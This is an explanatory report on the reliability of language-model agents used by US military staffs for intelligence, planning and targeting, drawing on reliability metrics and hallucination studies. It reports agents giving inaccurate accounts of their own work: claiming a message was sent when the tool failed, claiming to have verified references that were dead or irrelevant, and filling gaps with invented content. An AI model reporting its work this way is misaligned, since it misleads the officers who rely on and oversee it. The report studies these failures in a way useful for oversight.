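# Unreliable Language-Model Agents in Military Command and Intelligence Work

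## How language-model agents came into headquarters and intelligence work

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a user; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Armed forces now use such models to summarise intelligence, draft plans and orders, and propose targets, tasks that military staff did entirely themselves until recently. Most of the public record of this use comes from the United States. In a growing share of the work, the model runs as an agent, meaning it works through a task over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

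### What a staff does

A staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information for a commander, prepare the commander's decisions and turn them into orders. A brigade commander with several thousand soldiers has no time to read every patrol report or work out every fuel delivery, so the staff splits the work into intelligence, operations, logistics, personnel and communications. In *The Digital Battle Staff*, the retired US Army officer Marshall (2026) traces this division of labour to 1795, when Louis-Alexandre Berthier organised the headquarters of the French Army of Italy into departments for movements, secretariat, accounting and intelligence.

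A headquarters staff mostly produces documents. Those it makes for the commander are called staff products, and they include intelligence summaries of what the enemy did overnight, estimates of what the enemy can do next, plans, and orders. US Army staffs usually turn a mission into an order through the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP).

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above, and the staff collects maps, data and existing estimates and sets a timetable.
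2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires, what it knows of the enemy, the ground and its own forces, and what it has to assume. The commander then gives an initial commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose of the operation and the end state wanted, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits.
3. Course of action development. The staff designs several courses of action (COAs), each one a complete option for carrying out the mission that the commander can accept or reject.
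4. Course of action analysis. The staff plays each COA through against the enemy's likely replies, move by move.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the COAs against common criteria.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

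The steps feed one another. If mission analysis assumes that a bridge can carry tanks, every COA that crosses the bridge inherits the assumption.

Intelligence feeds this process through its own cycle. The commander tells the intelligence section what they need to know, for instance whether an enemy tank battalion will cross a river before Thursday. The section assigns its collectors (drones, satellites, radio intercept, patrols, informants) to find out. Specialists translate, locate and label the raw material. Analysts then compare the reports, judge how far to trust each one and write an assessment for the commander, whose next question restarts the cycle. The text gets shorter at every stage. Twenty pages of intercepts may become one paragraph, which must keep qualifiers such as "probably" and "single source".

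### From a model to an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it makes it an agent. That software gives the model a list of tools, such as a database search, a route calculator or a file editor, with instructions for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final message or reaches a limit on steps. Scale AI, which sells such systems to the Pentagon, lists the added parts as memory, tools and control logic.

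Suppose a brigade's enemy estimate places a battalion of 31 tanks in a wood west of a river. At 05:00 an intelligence officer tells an agent to update the estimate for the 06:00 briefing. The agent's first tool call searches the report database for the past twelve hours and returns three reports: a drone sighting of ten tanks on the road to the river, an intercepted radio message about fuel, and a patrol's report that the nearest bridge is down. The second call opens the current estimate. The third searches the order-of-battle database, which records enemy units, their equipment and their last known positions, and returns 31 tanks and a position four days old. The fourth uses a route calculator to find the distance from the sighting to the next usable crossing, and returns 22 kilometres.

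The model then writes three documents. The first is a revised estimate that the battalion is moving and could reach the crossing by mid-morning. The agent's fifth call saves this estimate over the old version. The sixth moves the battalion's symbol on the shared map, which creates the second document, a new map overlay. The seventh sends the third document, a one-paragraph summary, to the operations section. The agent then tells the officer that the estimate is up to date and has been distributed.

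The agent chose which records to fetch and changed records that other people rely on, whereas a chatbot would only have written a draft from whatever the officer pasted in. The officer has to open the log to see the steps the agent took between the instruction and its closing message.

### What the Pentagon has fielded

The widest American use is through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal giving its staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Within two months it had passed one million unique users, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million users by June 2026. On 22 September, James Mazol, a senior research official, put the number at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel,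 up from about 80,000 users of any generative AI when the administration took office. He thought that about 500,000 people used the portal nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

Most of these figures count people who have ever logged in, and they do not all agree. One day after the report of 1.7 million total users, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a top official's higher figure for a single week. Mazol's number may have been out of date, or the two officials may have counted different things. Either way, more than half of the department's people have tried the portal.

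On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative-AI portal. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that ChatGPT is there for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude is not included because the company wanted contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge called the label illegal in August. Mazol said the department will also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

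Users of the portal can also build agents. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official, said in April that staff had made 100,000 in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, puts the later total above half a million. Nobody has published how many of these agents remain in use, or how many carry out several steps on their own rather than answer questions from a stored set of instructions. There is even less evidence of their quality. Glassman described a short-handed team that wrote a report to Congress with GenAI.mil in about a week and called it their best in five years. He did not name the report, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

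A second programme, Agent Network, is aimed directly at operations. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", but the system does not select or strike targets on its own. Speaking about agents in general, an intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

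### Maven and the war with Iran

US forces use the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, to combine intelligence, propose targets and plan strikes. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its own access to Maven again on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon's AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November, declined to confirm the name of Maven's director (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

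Two different technologies go by the name Maven. The original Project Maven, begun in 2017, used computer vision to sort drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Claude was added only in late 2024. An image recogniser labels objects in images, usually with a confidence score. It can miss an object or mislabel one, such as mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher, and it does so more often when the light, angle or terrain differs from its training images. A language model works on text. It can drop a qualification, merge two reports into one event or add a detail that no report contains, and the resulting sentence reads as smoothly as a correct one. A single entry on a target list may rest on both technologies, so a commander cannot use an error rate measured on drone footage to judge the reliability of the entry's written justification.

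US forces used the combined system heavily in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury. According to Klare, commanders could have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It also matched targets to friendly units and proposed munitions and lines of attack. Citing the *Washington Post*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces struck some 13,000 targets over 38 days.

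Those figures measure output. They do not show how many of the first 1,000 targets were new and how many came from lists that planners had drawn up before the war. They also do not show how long an officer spent on each target, since many officers can review targets in parallel. Nor do they measure accuracy, which became an urgent question after a US missile hit a school at Minab on the first day, though it remains unclear whether AI played any part.

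### The case for agents on the staff

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar and Army reserve officer at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and Matthew Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer at Scale AI, make the fullest argument for going further. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, they argue that the Napoleonic staff is too slow for modern war and that AI can cut decision time from days to minutes. In an earlier essay, *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) imagine intelligence, logistics and planning agents that rework a war plan overnight and present the changes, with their risks, to humans in the morning.

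Agents could make headquarters smaller as well as faster. Jensen writes in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that headquarters have grown with every new kind of information, until extra people mainly add coordination work. Large command posts also emit radio signals and stay in one place, so an enemy can find and shell them. Russia lost so many in Ukraine that one area became known as the "Graveyard of Command Posts". A small team with agents could move and hide. It could also consider more options, because agents can vary the assumptions behind a plan and play the enemy repeatedly, while officers use the hours they once spent on slides to ask what might go wrong. The Belfer Center has published a related hope that an agent in the planning cell would reduce groupthink and the wish to please superiors.

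Jensen and Strohmeyer would keep people on the staff. They compared three staff designs and preferred the "Adaptive" one, in which humans and agents continuously revise a plan. They also want officers to be able to verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. Jensen concedes that general-purpose models contain more knowledge of pop culture than of war, and that untrained users rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves. The advocates disclose their interests. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the CSIS report, and Scale AI does substantial business with the Pentagon.

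The argument about survival is the strongest, because a smaller headquarters is harder to find regardless of how well its software works. The argument about speed is weaker. An agent may draft an estimate in ten seconds, but this saves little time if an officer then needs forty minutes to trace it back to its reports. Skipping that check saves time but risks missing an error. Cutting staff makes this worse, because it removes people who might have noticed a mistake or done the work by hand when the network went down. The case for using agents therefore depends on how often they fail and in what ways.

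The agent in the imaginary brigade can fail in several ways without enemy interference. It may hallucinate, stating as fact something that is neither true nor supported by its sources, such as the presence of a second tank battalion. It may use outdated data, treating a record that is no longer true as current, such as the position from four days ago. It may misread the commander's intent and recommend blowing up a crossing that the commander wants for a later advance. Errors may build up over a long task, so that one wrong grid reference leads to mistakes in the route, the map and the summary. The agent may also report a false success, telling the officer that the summary has gone out when the messaging tool returned an error.

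This report does not cover enemies who plant text to mislead an agent, or models that pursue hostile aims of their own. These are separate dangers that need different defences.

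## What it means for an agent to be reliable

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A manufacturer can promise that a pump will run for 10,000 hours at between 5 and 40 degrees. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the same standard to AI and argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of conditions and documented evidence. Calling a staff agent "95% reliable" means little until someone has defined a failed estimate and specified which model, databases and users the figure applies to.

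*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) explains why the classical definition fits agents badly. An agent can reach the right answer by doing something forbidden, such as opening a file it had no authority to read. Users can ask it for almost anything, so there is no fixed set of requests for computing a failure rate. The software and data around it also keep changing. The researchers therefore measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour directly and treat the result as a working substitute until the field agrees on something more formal.

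Reliability differs from capability, accuracy and trustworthiness. Capability is what an agent can do, even if it only succeeds some of the time. Accuracy is the share of test tasks it gets right. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. Trustworthiness is broader and includes fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. For example, an agent that ranks officers for promotion could be highly reliable and still unfair.

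### Four dimensions

The Princeton group surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries where failures can kill people, and found the same four concerns in all of them. The imaginary brigade's agent, which updates the enemy estimate before the morning briefing, can illustrate each one.

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it runs on the same inputs. Suppose an intelligence officer gives an agent the same three reports twice. At 05:00 it concludes that a tank battalion is heading for a crossing, and at 05:10 it concludes that the battalion is refuelling in place. One answer may be right, but the officer cannot know which.

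An agent is robust if it keeps performing well when something changes that should not matter. A robust agent copes when a new officer asks for "an update on enemy armour" instead of "a revised enemy estimate", when the order-of-battle database starts returning dates in another format, or when a search tool times out.

Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. An officer who receives ten estimates and has time to check three could use confidence scores to choose which three. For this, the scores need both calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and discrimination, meaning that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. An agent that gives every estimate 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the officer choose what to check.

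Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. An accuracy score counts one failure whether the agent misspells a village's name, which wastes a minute of someone's time, or sends a movement order to the wrong battalion, which could get people killed.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Outcome consistency, the simplest of the study's twelve metrics, shows what accuracy leaves out. The researchers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is

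(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Two hypothetical agents each face 100 staff tasks and succeed 90% of the time. Agent A always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. Its probability of success, p, is 1 on each of the 90, which gives a score of (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1, and 0 on each of the ten, which gives (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task, so each task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the agent's outcome consistency is also 0.64.

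A headquarters can plan around agent A. If a trial shows that it always gets river-crossing timetables wrong, the staff can give those to a human and let the agent do the rest. The staff can't divide the work this way with agent B, because any of its products could be wrong and someone has to check them all. Even if it does only one task each morning, it has only a 59% chance of completing five mornings without an error.

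Agent A's advantage depends on the headquarters finding the ten tasks it gets wrong before those errors matter, which takes trials on realistic staff work. If agent B's errors are independent, running it three times and taking the majority answer raises its success rate to about 97%, while agent A would repeat its mistake three times. Voting works for a fuel total, but it helps little with a plan that has no single right answer, and not at all with a message that has already been sent.

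A high consistency score is also no proof of quality, since an agent that fails every time scores 1.

### What the Princeton tests found

The study used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent looks up bookings, changes them and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

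Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the logs for broken rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over both benchmarks. The table gives the range across the 15 agents and the scores of the most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right. The best possible score on every metric is 1.

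| Dimension | Metric | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| | Same cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
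| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Brier score (both combined) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy climbed steadily over two years of releases, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

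Those two ranges exaggerate the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability, because reliability scores start high and have little room to rise. The most accurate agent fails about three quarters fewer tasks than the least accurate, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is about half as large. Some of that reliability gain also comes from higher accuracy itself. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it scores as more predictable whenever it gets more answers right. Consistency is less affected by accuracy, and it clearly improves less, from 0.72 overall for the least accurate agent to 0.77 for the most accurate.

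For a headquarters, the discrimination score may be the most worrying number in the table. It is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it got right than about one it got wrong. The most accurate agent scored 54%, and guessing would score 50%. An officer who used that agent's confidence to decide which estimates to check would do about as well by picking them at random.

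The near-perfect scores for handling tool failures deserve less weight. The published test code interferes with 20% of tool calls but retries them itself, so only about 2% end in an error that the agent has to handle. A command post with a failing radio link would be a much harder test. The agents had more trouble with reworded requests, and the worst of them lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

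The consistency figures are probably a little too high as well. With only five runs per task, chance inflates the scores on average, so agent B, whose true score is 0.64, would average 0.71. Where the models allowed it, the researchers also switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice, which many real deployments leave on.

The group has already corrected two problems in its own work, and neither correction changed the main conclusion. An early formula gave a task zero unless every run had the same result, which produced outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The researchers also found that agents could get some GAIA answers from a stored file or from copies on the web, and they blocked access to both.

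The newest models in the tracker came out in spring 2026. All were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, ran 18 models on routine office tasks and counted only the tasks that a model completed in all five attempts. GPT-5.5 came first with 52%, according to Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. These measurements don't cover the models released in autumn 2026, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

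Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but the authors concede that its progress may not be slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The authors doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

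The paper's own data show why averaging safety into overall reliability would be misleading. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. The least accurate agent broke a rule on a third of its tasks and still scored 0.77 for safety. Its overall reliability was 0.69, so averaging safety in would have raised it to 0.71. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker, the average violation was of medium severity or worse for ten of the 15 agents.

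Other industries set limits on dangerous failures. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators set maximum response times for reactors' digital computers and model thousands of ways a plant can fail. For industrial control systems in general, the strictest level of the IEC 61508 standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The best agent in the tracker broke a rule on about 1 task in 100.

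The comparison is rough, since a task is not a flight hour and most broken rules are not catastrophes. More importantly, tests of this size cannot show that an agent meets such a limit. An agent that made no dangerous errors in 955 runs (191 tasks, five times each) could still have a true error rate as high as about 1 in 300. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous error.

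Few staff products need that standard. The authors think the accuracy required depends on how much the agent does alone. An agent that drafts for an officer who reads every line can be useful at 90% accuracy, provided the officer catches the errors. For agents that act alone where the stakes are high, the authors think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they do not believe language-model agents are on course for that.

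### Who tests agents before US forces use them

The Pentagon's AI office, called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until it was renamed in November, writes policy and guidance. The armed services and defence agencies carry it out and find their own staff to do so, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was assigned to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring.

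As of February 2026, that division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the GAO report. The council where the services share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that gap.

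GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. But four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much intelligence and planning work takes place. The Air Force complained that vendors disclosed too little about their models. Ten projects cannot represent the 378 the department had counted by February, and GAO examined oversight, not system performance.

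Testing an agent once before release would not be enough. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. GenAI.mil now has three model families, and test results for an agent running on Gemini may not hold for the same agent running on Grok. The suppliers' usual benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these tests because they measure almost only capability, as the Princeton group told the US standards institute NIST.

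The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. CDAO officials had said that other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, kept the council from meeting. They had also told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's reorganisation, so accepting the staffing recommendation does not yet mean hiring anyone. GAO's earlier recommendation that the Pentagon define and identify its AI workforce is still open.

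More broadly, the department holds that speed matters more. Its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, and redefines Responsible AI to include using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Its 2022 plan had presented Responsible AI as a way to go faster, because troops adopt tools they trust. The CDAO planned to field the first targeting agents on Agent Network within the programme's first year.

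## Invented facts in intelligence and planning documents

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact without support from its sources or the world. One of the three reports that reached the imaginary brigade's agent was an intercepted radio message about fuel. Suppose the agent's revised estimate adds that an enemy fuel company is in grid square 4172, a one-kilometre square on the map. The agent has hallucinated this position, because the radio message gave no location and the square is empty.

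OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a looser definition that covers any confident answer that isn't true. A headquarters needs the narrower definition because several other kinds of error also put untrue statements into a staff product, and those errors need different remedies.

| Error | Example | What an officer finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The estimate puts a fuel company in square 4172 | The radio message gives no location |
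| Honest misjudgement | The estimate predicts a river crossing by noon, but the battalion stops to refuel | The reports made a crossing look likely |
| Faithful copy of a bad source | The estimate counts ten tanks on the road, but they were lorries | The drone report also counts ten tanks |
| Lie | An officer reports reaching the bridge, knowing that the patrol turned back | The patrol's log contradicts the officer |

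A reader can catch the hallucination by opening the cited report, but correcting the drone operator's mistake requires another look at the road. A record that was accurate four days ago but is now out of date is a separate problem. Unlike a lie, a hallucination doesn't require an intent to deceive, and using the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

A lucky guess falls outside the definition. If a fuel company happened to be in square 4172, the agent's sentence would be true, even though the agent had no more basis for it. Staff usually can't tell whether a sentence is true before they act, so the practical test for an officer is whether the source supports it.

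### Why models invent facts

A language model first learns by predicting the text in a very large collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why a model trained this way makes false statements. Writing a true sentence is at least as hard as judging whether a given sentence is true. The researchers prove that a model at this stage generates false statements at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is true.

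A language model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns and the training text contains many correct examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that didn't appear often enough in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved an earlier version of this result, showing that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must invent some facts of this kind even under ideal conditions.

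A language model cannot infer an enemy battalion's position from its name, just as it cannot infer a person's birthday from theirs. Last night's position also does not appear in any training text. Without a report to draw on, the model can only guess or decline to answer.

Developers train models further after this first stage, and could use that training to teach them to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for declining.

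They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and score the answers accordingly:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold, a model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses three points at a threshold of 75% and nine at 90%. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, simplifies the scoring to plus one for a correct answer, zero for uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

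Ranking models by accuracy alone doesn't show how often they answer wrongly instead of declining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so a leaderboard would rank the older model slightly higher. But o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% of the questions and almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. The newer model is therefore far safer for an intelligence section, with nearly the same knowledge.

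This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce hallucination, but weaker evidence that it can eliminate it. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. The threshold also works only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In the Princeton tests, the most accurate agent's confidence barely separated its successes from its failures. Such an agent could decline half its tasks and still get many of the rest wrong.

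### What documents fix and what they leave

The standard remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model can then work from the intercept itself instead of what it absorbed in training. This suits language models well because condensing a text is easier than recalling facts. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report to summarise. Copilot summarised them well and kept the essential points when asked for other lengths and formats.

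That result is favourable but limited, because the researchers gave no error count, and the model is now old. They found Copilot less dependable on open questions about military uses, because it listed different uses on another day for no apparent reason. A NATO research group on military language models, whose work they describe, names hallucination among the behaviours that make commercial models unsuitable for some military uses.

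Retrieval works less well when the search finds nothing or only something close to what the user asked for. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read the logs of 900 agent runs by hand. Three openly available models each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved creating files, extracting lines from long texts, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Recurring failures included replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative and carrying on, and guessing how a database was organised without looking.

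An officer at a headquarters might ask an agent for the position of the 3rd Battalion when the database holds only the 2nd. If the agent gives the 2nd Battalion's position as the 3rd's, the answer contains a real position from a real record, and the officer cannot tell from the text that it belongs to the wrong unit.

The models Roig tested were not the strongest available even in December 2025, and they ran without the extended reasoning that many newer systems use. Size did not explain the differences between them. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did only slightly better on some of the uncertain tasks than a model with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 was much more reliable, and Roig attributes this to its additional training, because an earlier DeepSeek model with the same architecture scored lower. Developers can evidently train agents to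 check the data first.

A citation doesn't show that a claim is true either, because the agent generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its text. A link can lead to a real document that does not contain the claim. In the brigade's estimate, the sentence about the fuel company might give the radio intercept's correct number, but an officer who confirms only that the intercept exists has not checked what the sentence says about square 4172.

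### How often research agents fabricate

The largest relevant study is *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the AI Agent Team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker. The team tested agents that search the web, read what they find and write a long report with citations, which is close to what an intelligence analyst does with open sources.

The test had 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Seven experts rewrote the requests to specify length, scope and format, and added 419 checklist items for scoring the reports. Five language models labelled the failures in about 1,000 reports, and the team merged the labels into 51 concepts and then into 14 types of failure. Three human experts checked samples of 24 to 54 runs and discussed their disagreements until the definitions were stable.

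Just over 39% of the failures arose while the agents were writing, about 33% while they were finding and checking information, and 28% while they were reasoning and planning. The most common of the 14 types was "strategic content fabrication", the team's term for unsupported content that looks professional. It made up nearly 20% of all errors, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. The team saw only what the agents did and wrote, so it could not confirm the motive that "strategic" implies.

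One agent reported that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, a figure that is not public. Another listed 24 references and stated that it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. When agents could not access a database they had planned to use, they tended to keep the plan and fill the empty section with invented content. The Decoder describes this as a failure to adapt. In a command post, where networks fail and access rights differ between users, agents would often be locked out of databases.

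The 20% is a share of errors, not of reports or sentences. The study's published scores allow a better estimate of how often each system failed. For each category, the team converted the number of errors E on the 100 tasks into a score of 100 × cos(E/100 × π/2), and reversing the formula recovers E. The table lists these error counts beside citation accuracy, which is how often the cited source supports the claim.

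| System | Citation accuracy | Search and checking errors per 100 tasks | Writing errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 66% | 74 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 57% | 15 | 29 |
| MiroThinker | 42% | 83 | 90 |
| AFM | 24% | 61 | 88 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 5% | 59 | 80 |

Writing errors include fabrication and four other types, so the last column gives only an upper limit on fabrication. Gemini made fewer than half as many writing errors as o3, although more of o3's citations held up. A buyer who chose between them by citations alone would have picked o3, which made more errors of every other kind in the table.

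In the study, o3 averaged about 77 effective citations per report. At 66% accuracy, that implies roughly 40 more that did not support the text, and a reader would have to open the citations to find out which ones.

Perplexity's 5% is so low that trouble fetching the linked pages may explain part of it. The team attributes low scores and gaps in the data to harder prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models that labelled the failures, which could have favoured the agent built on it. All these systems date from 2025, and newer models are more accurate, so the failure counts are probably too high for the agents that staffs use in late 2026. The types of failure are more likely to carry over.

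A low error rate per statement can still put errors in many documents. If each intelligence summary contains 40 factual statements, and each statement has a 1% chance of being invented, about one summary in three will contain at least one invented statement.

### From a summary to an order

The invented fuel company becomes more dangerous as reports of it pass through the headquarters. In this example, each later document correctly copies the company's location from the one before, but the documents stop mentioning that the location is in doubt.

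1. The intelligence summary reads: "A fuel company is probably in grid square 4172 (single radio intercept)." The citation is real. A reader who opened the intercept would find no location in it.
2. The enemy estimate uses the summary as its source. A second agent, told to keep the text short, writes that the fuel company in square 4172 can sustain an advance of two days. The words "probably" and "single radio intercept" have gone, and the citation now points to the summary.
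3. The target list has columns for the type of target, its location, its priority and its source. The fuel company becomes one row, with the enemy estimate as the source. The form has no column for doubt.
4. The order tells an artillery battalion to strike the fuel company in square 4172 at 09:00. Orders give instructions, and a gun crew has no use for a probability.

The estimate omits the doubt recorded in the summary and no longer links directly to the intercept. From then on, an officer who checks a document against its stated source will find that the two agree on the location. To catch the error, someone has to go back three documents and read the radio message itself. Target vetting, in which analysts check the information behind a proposed target, should include that step, but it will miss the error if the analysts stop at the estimate.

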